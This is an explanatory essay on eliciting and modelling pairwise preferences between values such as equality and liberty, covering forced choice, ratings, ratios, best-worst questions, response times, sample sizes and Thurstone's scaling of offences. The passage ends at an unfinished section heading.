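# Eliciting and combining pairwise preferences between values when the answers are inconsistent or incomplete

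## What is a preference probability?

Pairwise comparison finds out what people prefer by showing them two items at a time and asking which they would choose, or which matters more. An item can be almost anything, such as a political value, an outcome, a criminal offence or a patient on a waiting list. *The Method of Paired Comparisons*, an online introduction, describes the method as nearly 150 years old. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers use it, and more recently computer scientists do too. They often report results such as "equality is preferred to liberty with probability 0.7". The number 0.7 is a preference probability, which is the probability that one item in a pair is preferred to the other.

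The sentence doesn't say whose preference it describes. It could mean that one person, answering repeatedly, picks equality 70% of the time, or that 70% of a group pick equality when each member answers once. It could also mean that one person, answering once, reports a preference of strength 0.7, or 70% confidence that she would choose equality. These are all numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse.

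### Three readings of 0.7

Suppose an interviewer asks Anna to choose between equality and liberty on twenty separate days, with enough other questions in between that she does not repeat a remembered answer. She picks equality on fourteen of those days. Here the preference probability is 14/20, or 0.7, and it describes how Anna's own answers vary. It is a reasonable estimate of the chance that she will pick equality the next time she is asked, but it can't be used to predict her neighbours' answers.

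In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people who compare the same two things repeatedly give different judgements. He concluded that the impression a thing makes on an observer fluctuates, which would make this variation involuntary. *Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) develops models in which a person gives different answers to the same question on purpose. If Anna is doing that, her six answers for liberty are as much a part of her preference as her fourteen for equality. So without some explanation of why she gave those six answers, fourteen out of twenty does not establish that Anna "really" prefers equality.

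Now suppose that a hundred residents of a town answer once each, and seventy pick equality. Lu and Saito, in *Repeated Choice*, call this the population interpretation. Every resident may have a firm view. If so, 0.7 describes a division between people, and a council that puts equality first will face the same thirty opponents next month as today. Anna's 0.7 describes how one person's answers vary from day to day, so it involves no such minority.

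The World Values Survey, an international research programme that puts the same questionnaire to people in many countries, provides real figures of the population kind. One of its questions is whether freedom or equality is more important. According to the catalogue entry for the World Values Survey's *Freedom and Equality* (2024), 1,972 of the 2,596 respondents in the United States data file for 2017 chose freedom (76%) and 600 chose equality (23.1%). In the World Values Survey file for the Netherlands in 2022, 1,482 of 2,145 chose freedom (69.1%) and 401 chose equality (18.7%). These are raw counts of cases, not estimates for either country, but any such estimate also has to deal with people who did not choose. There are 262 such cases in the Dutch file, 149 of them because the respondent did not know, and 24 in the American file. Freedom's share is larger in the American file when all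 respondents are counted, but slightly larger in the Dutch file when only those who chose are counted (78.7% against 76.7%).

Pairwise choice data have the same form whether they come from a divided population or a wavering individual. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) describes a single space of possible results that covers both N people who judge each pair once and one person who judges each pair N times. There are also cases in between. In a town of a hundred Annas, each of whom picks equality with probability 0.7 whenever anyone asks, one round of questions would again give about seventy answers for equality, so a survey that asks once could not distinguish this town from the town of firm views. A second round would distinguish them, because people with firm views would all repeat their first answers, while each Anna would do so with probability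 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and about forty-two would switch.

Thurstone knew that extending his method from one judge to many required an extra assumption. The method places items on a scale by treating the impressions each item makes as a bell curve around a typical impression. This is part of how Thurstone defines the scale for one judge, but it becomes an empirical claim when applied to a group. He thought the claim was safe for things like handwriting samples, so long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Groups often split in this way over political values, so the assumption is weakest where it would be most useful here.

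On the last reading, Anna answers once, with a number. Its meaning depends on what the researcher asked for. In work on fuzzy preference relations, people state a degree of preference. Herrera-Viedma and colleagues (2004), for example, use 1/2 for indifference and 1 for absolute preference. If Anna states 0.7 on this scale, she moderately prefers equality. She might well pick equality on all twenty days, in which case her preference probability on the repeated-answers reading would be 1.

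Some economists instead ask people how likely they would be to choose each option. Blass, Lach and Manski (2010), in *Using elicited choice probabilities to estimate random utility models*, did this to study preferences about the reliability of electricity supply, because a questionnaire scenario usually contains less information than a person would have when making the real choice. Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024), in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, similarly argue that short scenarios can strike people as incomplete, and that a probability lets them express the resulting uncertainty. If Anna's 0.7 is this kind of probability, she expects to side with equality in most of the circumstances she can imagine. If she learned how high the tax would be and who would pay it, her 0.7 might change to 0 or 1, whereas there is no reason to expect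 this of a 0.7 that represents a moderate degree of preference.

None of these numbers, by itself, measures how much better equality is. Nearly everyone offered a choice between £10 and £10.01, with nothing else at stake, will take the larger sum nearly every time, so a difference of one penny can produce a preference probability close to 1. A person choosing between two careers may stay near 0.5 even though the choice has large consequences. In the divided town, the seventy may care a little and the thirty a lot, or the other way round. A stated degree comes closest to an amount, but the scale stops at 1. Anna could give a 1 to both equality over liberty and equality over tidy streets, even if one difference is larger than the other, and we can't tell whether her 0.7 means the same as someone else's. Some statistical models turn preference probabilities into distances on a scale, as Thurstone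 did with a list of criminal offences, but they need added assumptions about how choices vary.

### Preference, ordering and amount

Several ordinary words have exact meanings in this field, and the later arguments depend on them.

- To have a preference is to rank one item above another: Anna prefers equality to liberty if she puts equality first.
- Indifference is the judgement that two items are equally good, as most people feel about two £10 notes.
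- Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. Someone who puts equality above liberty, and liberty above security, then also puts equality above security.
- Preferences are complete if, for every pair, the person either prefers one item or finds the two equally good. A person with no view of any kind on liberty against security has incomplete preferences (and may think the two incomparable, which is different from thinking them equal).
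- An ordering is a ranking of all the items that comes from complete and transitive preferences, for instance equality first, liberty second, security third.
- Ordinal information concerns order only, like the list of who came first, second and third in a race.
- Cardinal information includes the size of the gaps, like the finishing times.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies these standard notions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It explains that if preferences are complete and transitive, one can assign each item a number, its utility, so that the preferred item of any pair has the higher number. Any other numbers in the same order represent the preferences equally well. For example, equality 3, liberty 2, security 1 represents the same ordering as equality 100, liberty 2, security 1. An ordering alone therefore contains no cardinal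 information.

Preference probabilities contain more information than an ordering. A common convention discards the extra information by counting a person as preferring A to B whenever she chooses A more than half the time. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* objects that this treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same finding.

Many experiments use forced choice, in which people must pick one of two items and cannot answer "equal" or "cannot decide". The answers are therefore complete even if the underlying preferences are not, but they may still be intransitive. Three items make three pairs, which can be answered in eight patterns. Six of these are orderings, and the other two are cycles, in which preferences run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With five items, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns are orderings, so a careless or undecided respondent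 can easily produce a cycle. This is one reason tests of transitivity are hard to interpret.

### Why compare pairs at all?

Asking people to rate each value out of ten would be quicker than asking them to compare pairs, but ratings are harder to interpret. If one person gives equality, liberty and security 9, 8 and 9, and another gives them 5, 3 and 4, the first may care more about all three values or may just give higher marks. *Scaling of ratings* (Brown and Daniel, 1990) describes rating scales as efficient and widely used, and compares several methods of adjusting ratings that make different assumptions about the rating process. A person who compares two values does not have to decide what an 8 means, and cannot avoid the conflict between them by giving both top marks, which is tempting when nearly everyone approves of the values being rated.

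Another advantage of pairwise comparisons is that the answers overlap and can contradict each other, which makes it possible to check them for consistency. Ratings cannot form a cycle, because any three numbers fall into an order (perhaps with ties), so a rating exercise will give a tidy ranking of values even for someone who has never thought about them. Brown and Peterson (2009), in *An enquiry into the method of paired comparison*, describe a procedure for isolating an individual's inconsistent choices and use data from five studies to assess how consistent people's choices were and how well those choices held up when people were asked again.

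The number of questions grows quickly with the number of items. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items, because each item can be paired with n − 1 others and that counts every pair twice. Three values make 3 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. To learn how one person's answers vary, a researcher also has to repeat each question, so asking about ten values on twenty occasions takes 900 questions. Mazeika and colleagues worked with 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. Even with a machine answering, they found it too expensive to ask about every pair in large sets, so they used a procedure that picks the pairs likely to be most informative. With human respondents, gaps in the data appear with far fewer items.

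### Values in the abstract and values in a case

Thurstone wrote that the researcher has to specify what people are to judge before they compare anything. This is simple when they compare weights, but it is most of the difficulty when they compare "equality" and "liberty". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 93* reports that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that both concepts can be interpreted in different ways, and that whether they conflict depends on which interpretations one adopts. Two people who both choose "liberty" may therefore have compared different things.

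Political life also rarely presents the choice in the form that surveys give it. Philosophy Now's *Liberty and Equality* observes that most modern societies combine some personal liberty with some effort to reduce inequality. The blog essay *on the tension between equity and liberty* argues that people in the United States could have more of both than they have now, and that the conflict becomes serious when a society pushes either one near its limit. If so, the answer to "which matters more?" should depend on the starting point. A person could put equality first when the proposal is a 10% tax on large inheritances and liberty first when the proposal is to abolish inheritance, without having changed their mind.

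The alternative is to have people compare cases in which the values conflict, such as a particular tax against no tax, or a particular lockdown against none. *Trading off Liberty and Safety*, another blog essay, uses the World Values Survey's general question about freedom and security to examine whether a greater willingness to trade liberty for safety helps explain Australians' support for Covid lockdowns. It might, but someone who ranks freedom above security in general can still support a particular lockdown because she thinks it will be short or because her mother is ill.

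The weakness of using cases is that each answer concerns the whole case, including features unrelated to either value. To infer a preference between equality and liberty, a researcher needs many cases that differ in the right ways. Averaging over those cases is another way a probability of 0.7 can arise, since Anna might choose the more equal option in seven cases out of ten without wavering about any of them.

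### An example with three values

The following numbers are invented so that the reader can compare different methods on the same data. One hundred people judge three values: equality, liberty and security. Each person answers each of the three forced-choice questions once.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| Equality or liberty | 70% | 30% |
| Liberty or security | 60% | 40% |
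| Security or equality | 55% | 45% |

These are population figures. They do not include how firmly anyone holds a view, or which people gave which combination of answers. (Nor do they resemble the survey data above, where most respondents in both countries put freedom ahead of equality.)

Together, the three results form a cycle. Most people prefer equality to liberty, most prefer liberty to security, and most prefer security to equality. Whichever value one ranks first, a majority prefers one of the others to it. Each result is unremarkable on its own: one majority is large, one is moderate and one is narrow.

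## How are people asked, and what does each method measure?

The wording of a question determines which kind of preference probability it measures. The table shows six formats for asking Anna about roughly the same issue.

| Format | Sample question | What the answers give |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, put once to many people | "Which matters more to you, equality or liberty? Pick one." | A share of a population |
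| Forced choice, repeated to one person | The same question on twenty days, among other questions | How often one person gives each answer |
| Graded answer or slider | "Is equality much more important than liberty, slightly more, equally, slightly less or much less?" | A stated degree |
| Stated percentage | "What is the percent chance that you would vote for the more equal of these two budgets?" | One person's forecast of her own choice |
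| Ratio judgement | "How many times as important as liberty is equality, from 1 to 9?" | A stated ratio |
| Best-worst choice | "Of equality, liberty and security, which matters most to you, and which least?" | All or part of a ranking |

### Forced choice

Forced choice is the easiest format to answer, but its results are easy to misread. When many people answer once each, the share choosing an option includes both people who prefer it and people who have no view. Suppose forty of a hundred residents firmly prefer equality to liberty, and the other sixty have no view and pick at random. About thirty of the sixty will pick equality, so the survey will show about 70% for equality, the same as in a town where seventy people firmly prefer equality and thirty firmly prefer liberty. A "cannot decide" option would help distinguish the two towns, though it has its own difficulties.

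A population figure may also fail to describe any individual. In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had eighty students compare every pair of ten offences. The pooled answers fitted Thurstone's kind of scale extremely well, and the scale resembled the one Thurstone had found six decades earlier. But when Borg looked at individual students, he found that much of the average came from distinct subgroups, who sorted the offences into sets whose seriousness they could not compare. He concluded that the scale is a regularity of the population.

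Asking one person the same question repeatedly, as in Anna's twenty days, is slow, and it assumes that her preference doesn't change over that time. Anna's fourteen answers for equality might be scattered over the twenty days, or they might be the first fourteen, followed by six for liberty. The second case looks more like a change of mind on day fifteen, but the proportion is 0.7 either way, so a researcher who keeps only the total can't distinguish the two.

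Even a perfectly measured proportion doesn't show how large a preference is. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this problem for a common model in which people compare two items with some random error. The probability of choosing the better item depends on the gap between the items divided by the amount of error, so if both double, the probability stays the same. If Anna and her neighbour both choose equality 70% of the time, Anna may see a large difference and judge it erratically, while her neighbour sees a small difference and judges it steadily. Most of the other formats are meant to capture information that a choice alone leaves out.

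### How many answers are enough?

A proportion based on a limited number of answers would vary somewhat if the researcher repeated the study. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true preference probability and n is the number of independent answers. If p is 0.7, the standard error for Anna, who is asked twenty times, is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. The observed proportion will usually fall within two standard errors of the true value, here between 0.5 and 0.9, so twenty days of questions may not show whether she is nearly indifferent or nearly always picks equality. For 266 people asked once each, with the same p, the standard error is about 0.03 and the range is roughly 0.64 to 0.76. The larger survey gives a much better estimate of how the population divides, but because each person answers only once, it can't show how much any one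 of them wavers.

The formula assumes independent answers, but one person's answers often aren't independent. If Anna half remembers her earlier choices, or if a news story influences her answers for a whole week, those answers will share some of their error. Under the standard variance formula, a correlation of only 0.1 between any two of her twenty answers makes them about as informative as seven independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.10 to about 0.17.

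Small differences need far more data than most people expect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out how many answers it takes to establish that a split is not really 50–50. Under common statistical settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference), the number is about 2.63/d², where d is the distance between the true share and one half. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of answers:

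- a true share of 0.70 takes about 66 answers;
- a true share of 0.60 takes about 263;
- a true share of 0.55 takes about 1,050.

The invented example has a hundred respondents for all three pairs. If they are the whole town, there is no sampling error, and exactly 55% prefer security to equality. If they are a sample from a larger town, a hundred answers are enough to establish the 70% majority but not the other two. A survey of that size would detect a true 55% majority only about one time in six. The true share preferring security to equality could easily be below one half, and then the larger town would have no cycle.

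Lee's figures are best cases, because they count only people who choose. In the Dutch file of the World Values Survey, about 12% of respondents did not choose between freedom and equality. At that rate, a researcher would need nearly 1,200 people to get 1,050 usable answers. Correlation between respondents can matter more. If every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.0001, the number of answers needed rises from 1,050 to about 1,170. At 0.001, no number is enough, because the shared part of the error doesn't average out. Lee found almost no such correlation in his own data, but it is a real concern for a survey about security sent out in the week after a terrorist attack.

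Lee's data came from people comparing the outputs of AI systems, mostly on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors see answers from two language models and pick the better one. Among the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgements, six had shares within 0.10 of an even split, and the typical pair among those six would have needed about 500 judgements for a conclusive result. Lee argues that an inconclusive comparison often means the evaluators collected too little data, and shouldn't be read as a sign that the two models are equally good. Likewise, a survey that finds no significant difference between equality and security hasn't shown that people care about them equally.

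Besides adding respondents, researchers can narrow the set of questions. Lee also compared Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of tasks. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. A researcher who picks a few well-defined conflicts between equality and liberty might similarly get clearer results than one who uses every available case, but the results would cover only conflicts of that sort.

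### Order and position

Some respondents pick whichever item comes first, particularly when they have no strong view. Suppose ten of the hundred people in the example do this, and the other ninety divide evenly between security and equality. If the form always reads "security or equality", security gets 45 + 10 = 55 votes, which is the narrow majority in the example. If the form listed equality first, equality would get the 55 votes instead, and the cycle would disappear.

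The remedy is to randomise which item comes first, separately for each respondent and each pair. About five of the ten careless respondents will then see security first and five equality, and the expected result is 50–50. This stops position from favouring one item, but the careless answers remain and now pull every share towards one half. If 70% of the ninety attentive people prefer equality to liberty, the measured share will be (63 + 5)/100, or 68%. To find out how many people are answering by position, the researcher can show some of them the same pair twice, far apart and in opposite orders.

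The order of the questions needs randomising too. A respondent who has just put equality above liberty and liberty above security may put equality above security to look consistent, which makes her preferences seem more orderly than they are. Or a question about security may remind her of burglary and affect her next three answers. If each respondent gets a different order, these effects don't all push the same pair in the same direction. When one person answers over twenty days, the researcher draws a new order each day. The order of the items in a best-worst set also needs randomising, as does which value goes at which end of a slider.

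### Degrees and percentages

Graded answers let people report strength directly, but researchers must then turn the grades into numbers. Khorasani and colleagues work with data in which people marked how strongly they preferred one AI response to another, and by default they code the grades as 1, 2, 3 and so on, with equal steps. Nothing in the answers shows that the step from "slightly" to "clearly" is as large as the next one up. A slider has the same problem with finer gradations. Its handle also has to start somewhere, and a respondent who leaves it near the middle may be indifferent or may not have bothered to move it.

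Stated percentages have the advantage that researchers can check them against what people do. If Anna says 70% in many different choices, she should pick that option in about 70% of them. In *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Delavande and Manski asked an American panel percent-chance questions about voting every two weeks, in seven rounds, and afterwards asked the participants how they had voted. The percentages ordered people in much the same way as ordinary verbal answers did, and they predicted votes better than verbal answers could on their own. This supports the format, but people know far more about how they will vote next month than about how they would choose between two unfamiliar policies.

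The electricity study used the format to handle gaps in a hypothetical scenario. Pedersen, Mørkbak and Scarpa, in *Handling resolvable uncertainty from incomplete scenarios in future doctors' job choice*, applied it to future doctors choosing between jobs. They follow the economist Charles Manski in separating resolvable uncertainty, which a person expects to clear up by gathering information before a real choice, from unresolvable uncertainty. For example, a student may be unable to say which post she would take only because she doesn't know which town each one is in.

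A stated percentage still needs interpreting, because many people round to 0, 50 or 100, and a 50 can mean "exactly balanced" or "no idea". To infer preferences from percentages, economists also have to make an assumption about how the uncertainty behind them is distributed. Méango (2025), in *Is the distribution of resolvable uncertainty Type I extreme value?*, devised a test for one standard assumption. In the electricity study, Blass, Lach and Manski recommended a median-based estimation method, which depends much less on the exact values of the most extreme answers.

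### Ratios

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed his 1 to 9 scale in the 1970s as part of the analytic hierarchy process, a procedure for weighing the criteria in a decision. A 1 means two items are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. Even numbers are for cases in between. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if equality is rated 3 against liberty, liberty is rated 1/3 against equality.

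Ratios are harder to keep consistent than choices. Someone who says that equality is three times as important as liberty, and liberty twice as important as security, implies that equality is six times as important as security. If she then says it is four times as important, her answers conflict even though her ranking is transitive. The scale can also force such conflicts. If her first two answers are 5 and 3, consistency requires 15, but the scale stops at 9.

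It is also unclear what "three times as important" means. Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero. Length has one, but the zero in Celsius is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A person comparing equality with liberty may not have a zero point for importance in mind, and if she doesn't, the 3 is probably just a grade for how strong her preference is, not a ratio.

A ratio converts easily into something that looks like a preference probability. If equality is rated 3 and liberty 1, equality's share of the total is 0.75. Borg's study offers evidence on whether this share predicts choices, because his students both made forced choices and graded each pair as a ratio. Averaged over the group, the results correlated very highly, so Borg thought it reasonable to treat the ratios as direct estimates of the choice probabilities. This is evidence that changing the format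 made little difference, at least for the average seriousness of ten offences. But it doesn't show that the numbers matched, because the correlation would be just as high if every converted ratio were half as far from 0.5 as the corresponding choice probability.

### Best and worst

In a best-worst question, Anna picks the most and least important items in a set. Her most important item beats every other item, and every other item beats her least important one. With k items, these two picks settle 2k − 3 pairs, which is all 3 pairs for three items, 5 of the 6 for four items, and 9 of the 15 for six items.

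The best-worst format suits long lists of values, such as the one the psychologist Shalom Schwartz drew up for international comparison. His survey has people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, but other researchers have recast his list as best-worst questions. For instance, eleven values can be arranged in eleven sets of six, with each value appearing six times and each pair appearing together three times. A respondent picks the best and worst value in each set, and these 22 picks settle 99 comparisons. Asking about every pair once would take 55 questions. The share of sets in which equality beats liberty is a kind of preference probability, either for one person or, if responses are pooled, for a population.

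A drawback of best-worst questions is that a single answer can't contradict itself. If Anna would give cyclical answers to three separate pairs, one question about all three values won't reveal this, because once she picks the most and least important, the remaining value must go in the middle. In a larger set, the items in the middle stay unordered. The other values in the set may also affect the pick. For example, equality might do better against liberty when the other four values are tradition, conformity, power and pleasure than when they include benevolence.

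### The same people, asked in two ways

Studies that give the same people the same items in two formats are the best evidence on whether format matters. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, in three categories of fifty with five experts each. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. Agreement between the rankings of experts in the same category, on an index where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap remained when the researchers evened out the number of judgements, so the extra data from pairs doesn't fully explain it.

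However, the pairs alone produced no usable scale, because a painting that wins most of its comparisons may be a masterpiece among good paintings or a decent painting among bad ones. Zhao and colleagues used ratings on which the experts closely agreed to set the level, and the comparisons to set the order. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which ratings and rankings from the same annotators disagreed on a substantial fraction of the items, so the format can change which item comes out ahead as well as how reliable the result is.

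It is unclear how far this carries over to values. Agreement between experts is desirable if they have a common standard of brush technique to apply. But if Anna and her neighbour really disagree about liberty, a format that makes their answers more alike may only hide the disagreement.

### Response time

People tend to answer quickly when one option seems clearly better and slowly when the options seem close. A computer can record response times without extra effort from the respondent, so researchers have tried to use them to estimate how strong a preference is. Psychologists often explain the pattern with a drift-diffusion model, in which impressions for and against each option add up until the total reaches a threshold. The total reaches the threshold sooner when the difference between the options is larger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on earlier work with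 a simplified version of this model. The simplified model needed substantially less data when it used response times as well as choices.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, use response times to address a more basic problem. Suppose equality seems slightly better to Anna on most days, but liberty seems enormously better on a few. She might choose equality fourteen times out of twenty even though liberty is ahead on average. If her preference is for whichever value seems better on average, she prefers liberty, but we couldn't tell that from her choices alone.

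Response times could help show which value Anna prefers. If liberty seems enormously better to her on the few days she chooses it, she should answer quickly on those days. Under the condition that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give, Anna prefers equality if, within every possible time limit, she has given at least as many answers for equality as for liberty. This holds whatever the pattern of her day-to-day variation. If instead she gave four quick answers for liberty and only one for equality, choosing equality fourteen times out of twenty is not enough to show that she prefers it. The argument assumes that stronger feelings produce faster answers. If the variation is also symmetric, the same data can reveal her preferences between pairs of values she was never asked to compare.

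A choice can be easy without being important. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) assumes that the time a person spends depends on how easily she can distinguish the two options. People can tell £10 from £10.01 at once, even though the difference is only a penny.

Response times are also messy outside the laboratory, because some people read slowly and some questions are long. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. It uses only the order of the times, so a preference Anna expressed in one second counts as stronger than one she expressed in three. In simulations with invented response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to predict choices as well as a standard model that ignored times.

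The results with real people were much weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers had compared pairs of AI-written texts, with four judgements for each pair. Response time was a poor guide to the strength of a preference. The researchers suspect this is because the workers also had to record how strong each preference was and their reasons for it, so the time covered much more than making the choice. Asking people directly whether their preference was slight or clear improved performance on a separate test by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four workers did help, with a gain of 3 points. But agreement measures the share of people who prefer an option, here in a sample of only four, and using it as a measure of strength assumes that people agree more when each of them cares more. This is doubtful for values, since a town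 can divide evenly over something that everyone in it feels strongly about.

### Choices with written reasons

Another way to add information to a choice is to ask for the reasons behind it. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tried this with a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. In spring 2020, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies, such as "the municipality takes the lead and unburdens you" and "inhabitants do it themselves". They could then explain their choices in writing, and 876 of them gave a total of 3,229 explanations. Annotators marked which values each explanation mentioned, and Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

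No one in the consultation compared two values directly, so the researchers had to infer each person's ranking. Their simplest method uses only the points. They first made a table of which values are relevant to which policies, counting a value as relevant if at least twenty explanations for that policy mentioned it. A value's score for each person is the total number of points that person gave to the policies it is relevant to. For example, if someone gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points, cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. The weakness of this method is that cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six policies, so it scores 100 for everybody and comes first, or ties for first, however people divide their points.

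The other methods use the explanations. One counts how often a person mentions each value. Another starts from the points and corrects the table for each person. If she explains her support for a policy by mentioning cooperation and not the higher-ranked cost-effectiveness, the method stops counting that policy towards cost-effectiveness in her case. Liscio and colleagues base this on Samuel Scheffler's idea that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do, so a value that influenced her choice should appear in her explanation.

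The results depended heavily on the source of information. Leadership came last of the five values on average when ranked by points alone, but first when ranked by mentions alone.

To compare the methods, Liscio and colleagues had two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judge which of two values each participant ranked higher. The evaluators could also answer that the values were equal or that they did not know. They made 1,047 comparisons, and in more than a quarter of them the evaluator answered "I do not know" despite having read everything the participant wrote about the policies. Liscio and colleagues removed these answers, which left 766 comparisons. Both evaluators had judged the same comparison in 269 cases, and they agreed in 122 (45%). On those 122, a combination of the methods matched the evaluators 2.64 times as well as points alone did, and counting mentions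 did nearly as well as the combination.

This is decent evidence that explanations contain information that choices lack, but it is weaker than the factor of 2.64 suggests. The evaluators also read the explanations, which gave methods that rely on explanations an advantage in matching the evaluators' judgments. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right, which Liscio and colleagues acknowledge would have been the best test. Agreement was low partly because the researchers deliberately picked pairs on which their methods diverged, but that still leaves only 122 comparisons for judging the methods.

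The explanations may also echo the wording of the policies. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 came from people explaining their support for the policy in which the municipality "takes the lead", and 305 of the 391 mentions of self-determination came from people explaining their support for "inhabitants do it themselves". Some of the people who mentioned leadership no doubt care about it in general, but others may have liked the policy because it would save them trouble, and borrowed its wording when asked why.

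Liscio and colleagues treat a conflict between a person's choices and explanations as a reason to ask that person follow-up questions. They tested a procedure in which a language model labels the explanations, and the people whose points and explanations conflict most are questioned first. In a simulation on the same data, this worked no better overall than picking people at random. One likely reason is that many of the largest conflicts came from people who had written very little, so the mismatch mostly reflected missing text.

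## How do the answers become scores?

A pairwise survey produces a table showing, for each pair of values, the proportion of people who chose one over the other. With twenty values the table has 190 proportions, so it is hard to see which value people care about most. Researchers therefore usually fit a model that gives each value a score and predicts each proportion from the difference between the two values' scores. The scores are easier to use than the table, but they depend on assumptions that may not fit the answers.

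### Thurstone's nineteen offences

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone tried to measure moral judgements with methods psychologists had developed for sensations. He listed nineteen offences, including homicide, rape, perjury, smuggling and vagrancy, and paired each with every other, making 171 pairs. He had 266 students at the University of Chicago underline the more serious offence in each pair. This was a forced choice, so students were told to underline one even if they had to guess. Some students in a trial run had not known all the terms, so everyone in the main study got a sheet of definitions. No pair had more than five missing answers.

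Thurstone's table showed, for example, that 75.4% of the students thought forgery more serious than bootlegging. He later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that he had wanted a theory that would let him reconstruct proportions erased from such a table using those that remained. He could have filled the gaps with an ordinary regression, but he thought that would explain nothing about how people judge.

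### From a proportion to a distance

Suppose one student answers the same questions many times. Thurstone assumed that how serious an offence seems to her varies around a typical value, following a bell curve. When she compares two offences, she picks whichever seems worse at that moment, so she sometimes picks the one with the lower typical value.

Call the typical values k and a, and the standard deviations of the fluctuations σk and σa. If the two fluctuate independently, the difference between her momentary impressions also follows a bell curve, with mean k − a and standard deviation √(σk² + σa²). She picks k whenever this difference is above zero, so the proportion of times she picks k equals the area of the curve above zero. A table of the normal curve converts that proportion into a number of standard deviations, x, and the distance between the offences is then

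k − a = x√(σk² + σa²).

An even split gives x = 0, a 55% majority gives 0.13 and a 90% majority gives 1.28. If all offences fluctuate equally, a 90–10 split therefore implies about ten times the distance of a 55–45 split.

The independence assumption is a simplification. In his more general paper on comparative judgement, Thurstone included a correlation between the two fluctuations. A generous mood might make both items seem better, while contrast might make one seem worse because the other seems good. But if the correlation could differ for every pair, each pair would add an unknown correlation along with its observed proportion, and no amount of data could determine the scores.

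Even the simpler equation required too much arithmetic in 1927, so Thurstone began by assuming that √(σk² + σa²) was the same for all pairs, and used it as his unit of length. An offence's score is then its average x against the whole list. He shifted the scores so that vagrancy, the least serious offence, scored zero. He then dropped the assumption and used the scores to estimate a separate σ for each offence. He admitted that the shortcut was unsatisfactory in theory, but thought it would do little harm because each score is based on so many comparisons.

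He then worked backwards to see whether the scores reproduced the table. Seduction had a score of 2.273 and a σ of 0.438, and forgery had a score of 1.562 and a σ of 0.613. The difference between the scores is 0.711, and √(0.438² + 0.613²) is about 0.753, so x is 0.711/0.753, or 0.94. This corresponds to 83% of students judging seduction worse, and the actual figure was 82%.

Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. With 266 judges and a nearly even split, two standard errors come to about 6 points, so a few misses of this size among 171 pairs are unsurprising. The check is less demanding than it looks, though, because he had calculated the scores from the same proportions he was predicting. It shows that nineteen scores and nineteen fluctuations can summarise 171 proportions fairly well.

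### How an offence can win the vote and lose on score

When the students compared the two offences directly, 56% judged homicide worse than rape, but rape had the highest score and homicide the second highest. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain this, and 56% of 266 people is only about two standard errors from an even split. But the same reversal can happen with perfectly reliable data, because an offence's score depends on its comparisons with every other offence on the list.

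Suppose, as an invented example, that 56% of people put homicide above rape, 84% put homicide above arson and 93% put rape above arson. The corresponding z-scores are 0.15, 0.99 and 1.48. The direct comparison puts homicide ahead of rape by 0.15, but the comparisons with arson put rape ahead, by 1.48 to 0.99. Thurstone's method averages all the comparisons and leaves rape ahead by 0.06. With nineteen offences, the direct comparison has a weight of only 2/19 in the gap between the two scores, and comparisons with the other seventeen offences share the remaining 17/19.

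This pattern could arise if people disagree more about the seriousness of homicide than of rape. If "homicide" makes some students think of a planned murder and others of a fight that went too far, they will more often choose a lesser offence as the more serious one, even if homicide's typical seriousness is the highest on the list. A method that assumes judgments vary equally for every offence will then place homicide too low on the scale.

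Rape could score as worse than homicide even if most people don't think it is worse. The scores also depend on which offences the researcher included. Homicide might have come first if the list had contained more offences against which it did relatively well.

### Treating 266 people as one

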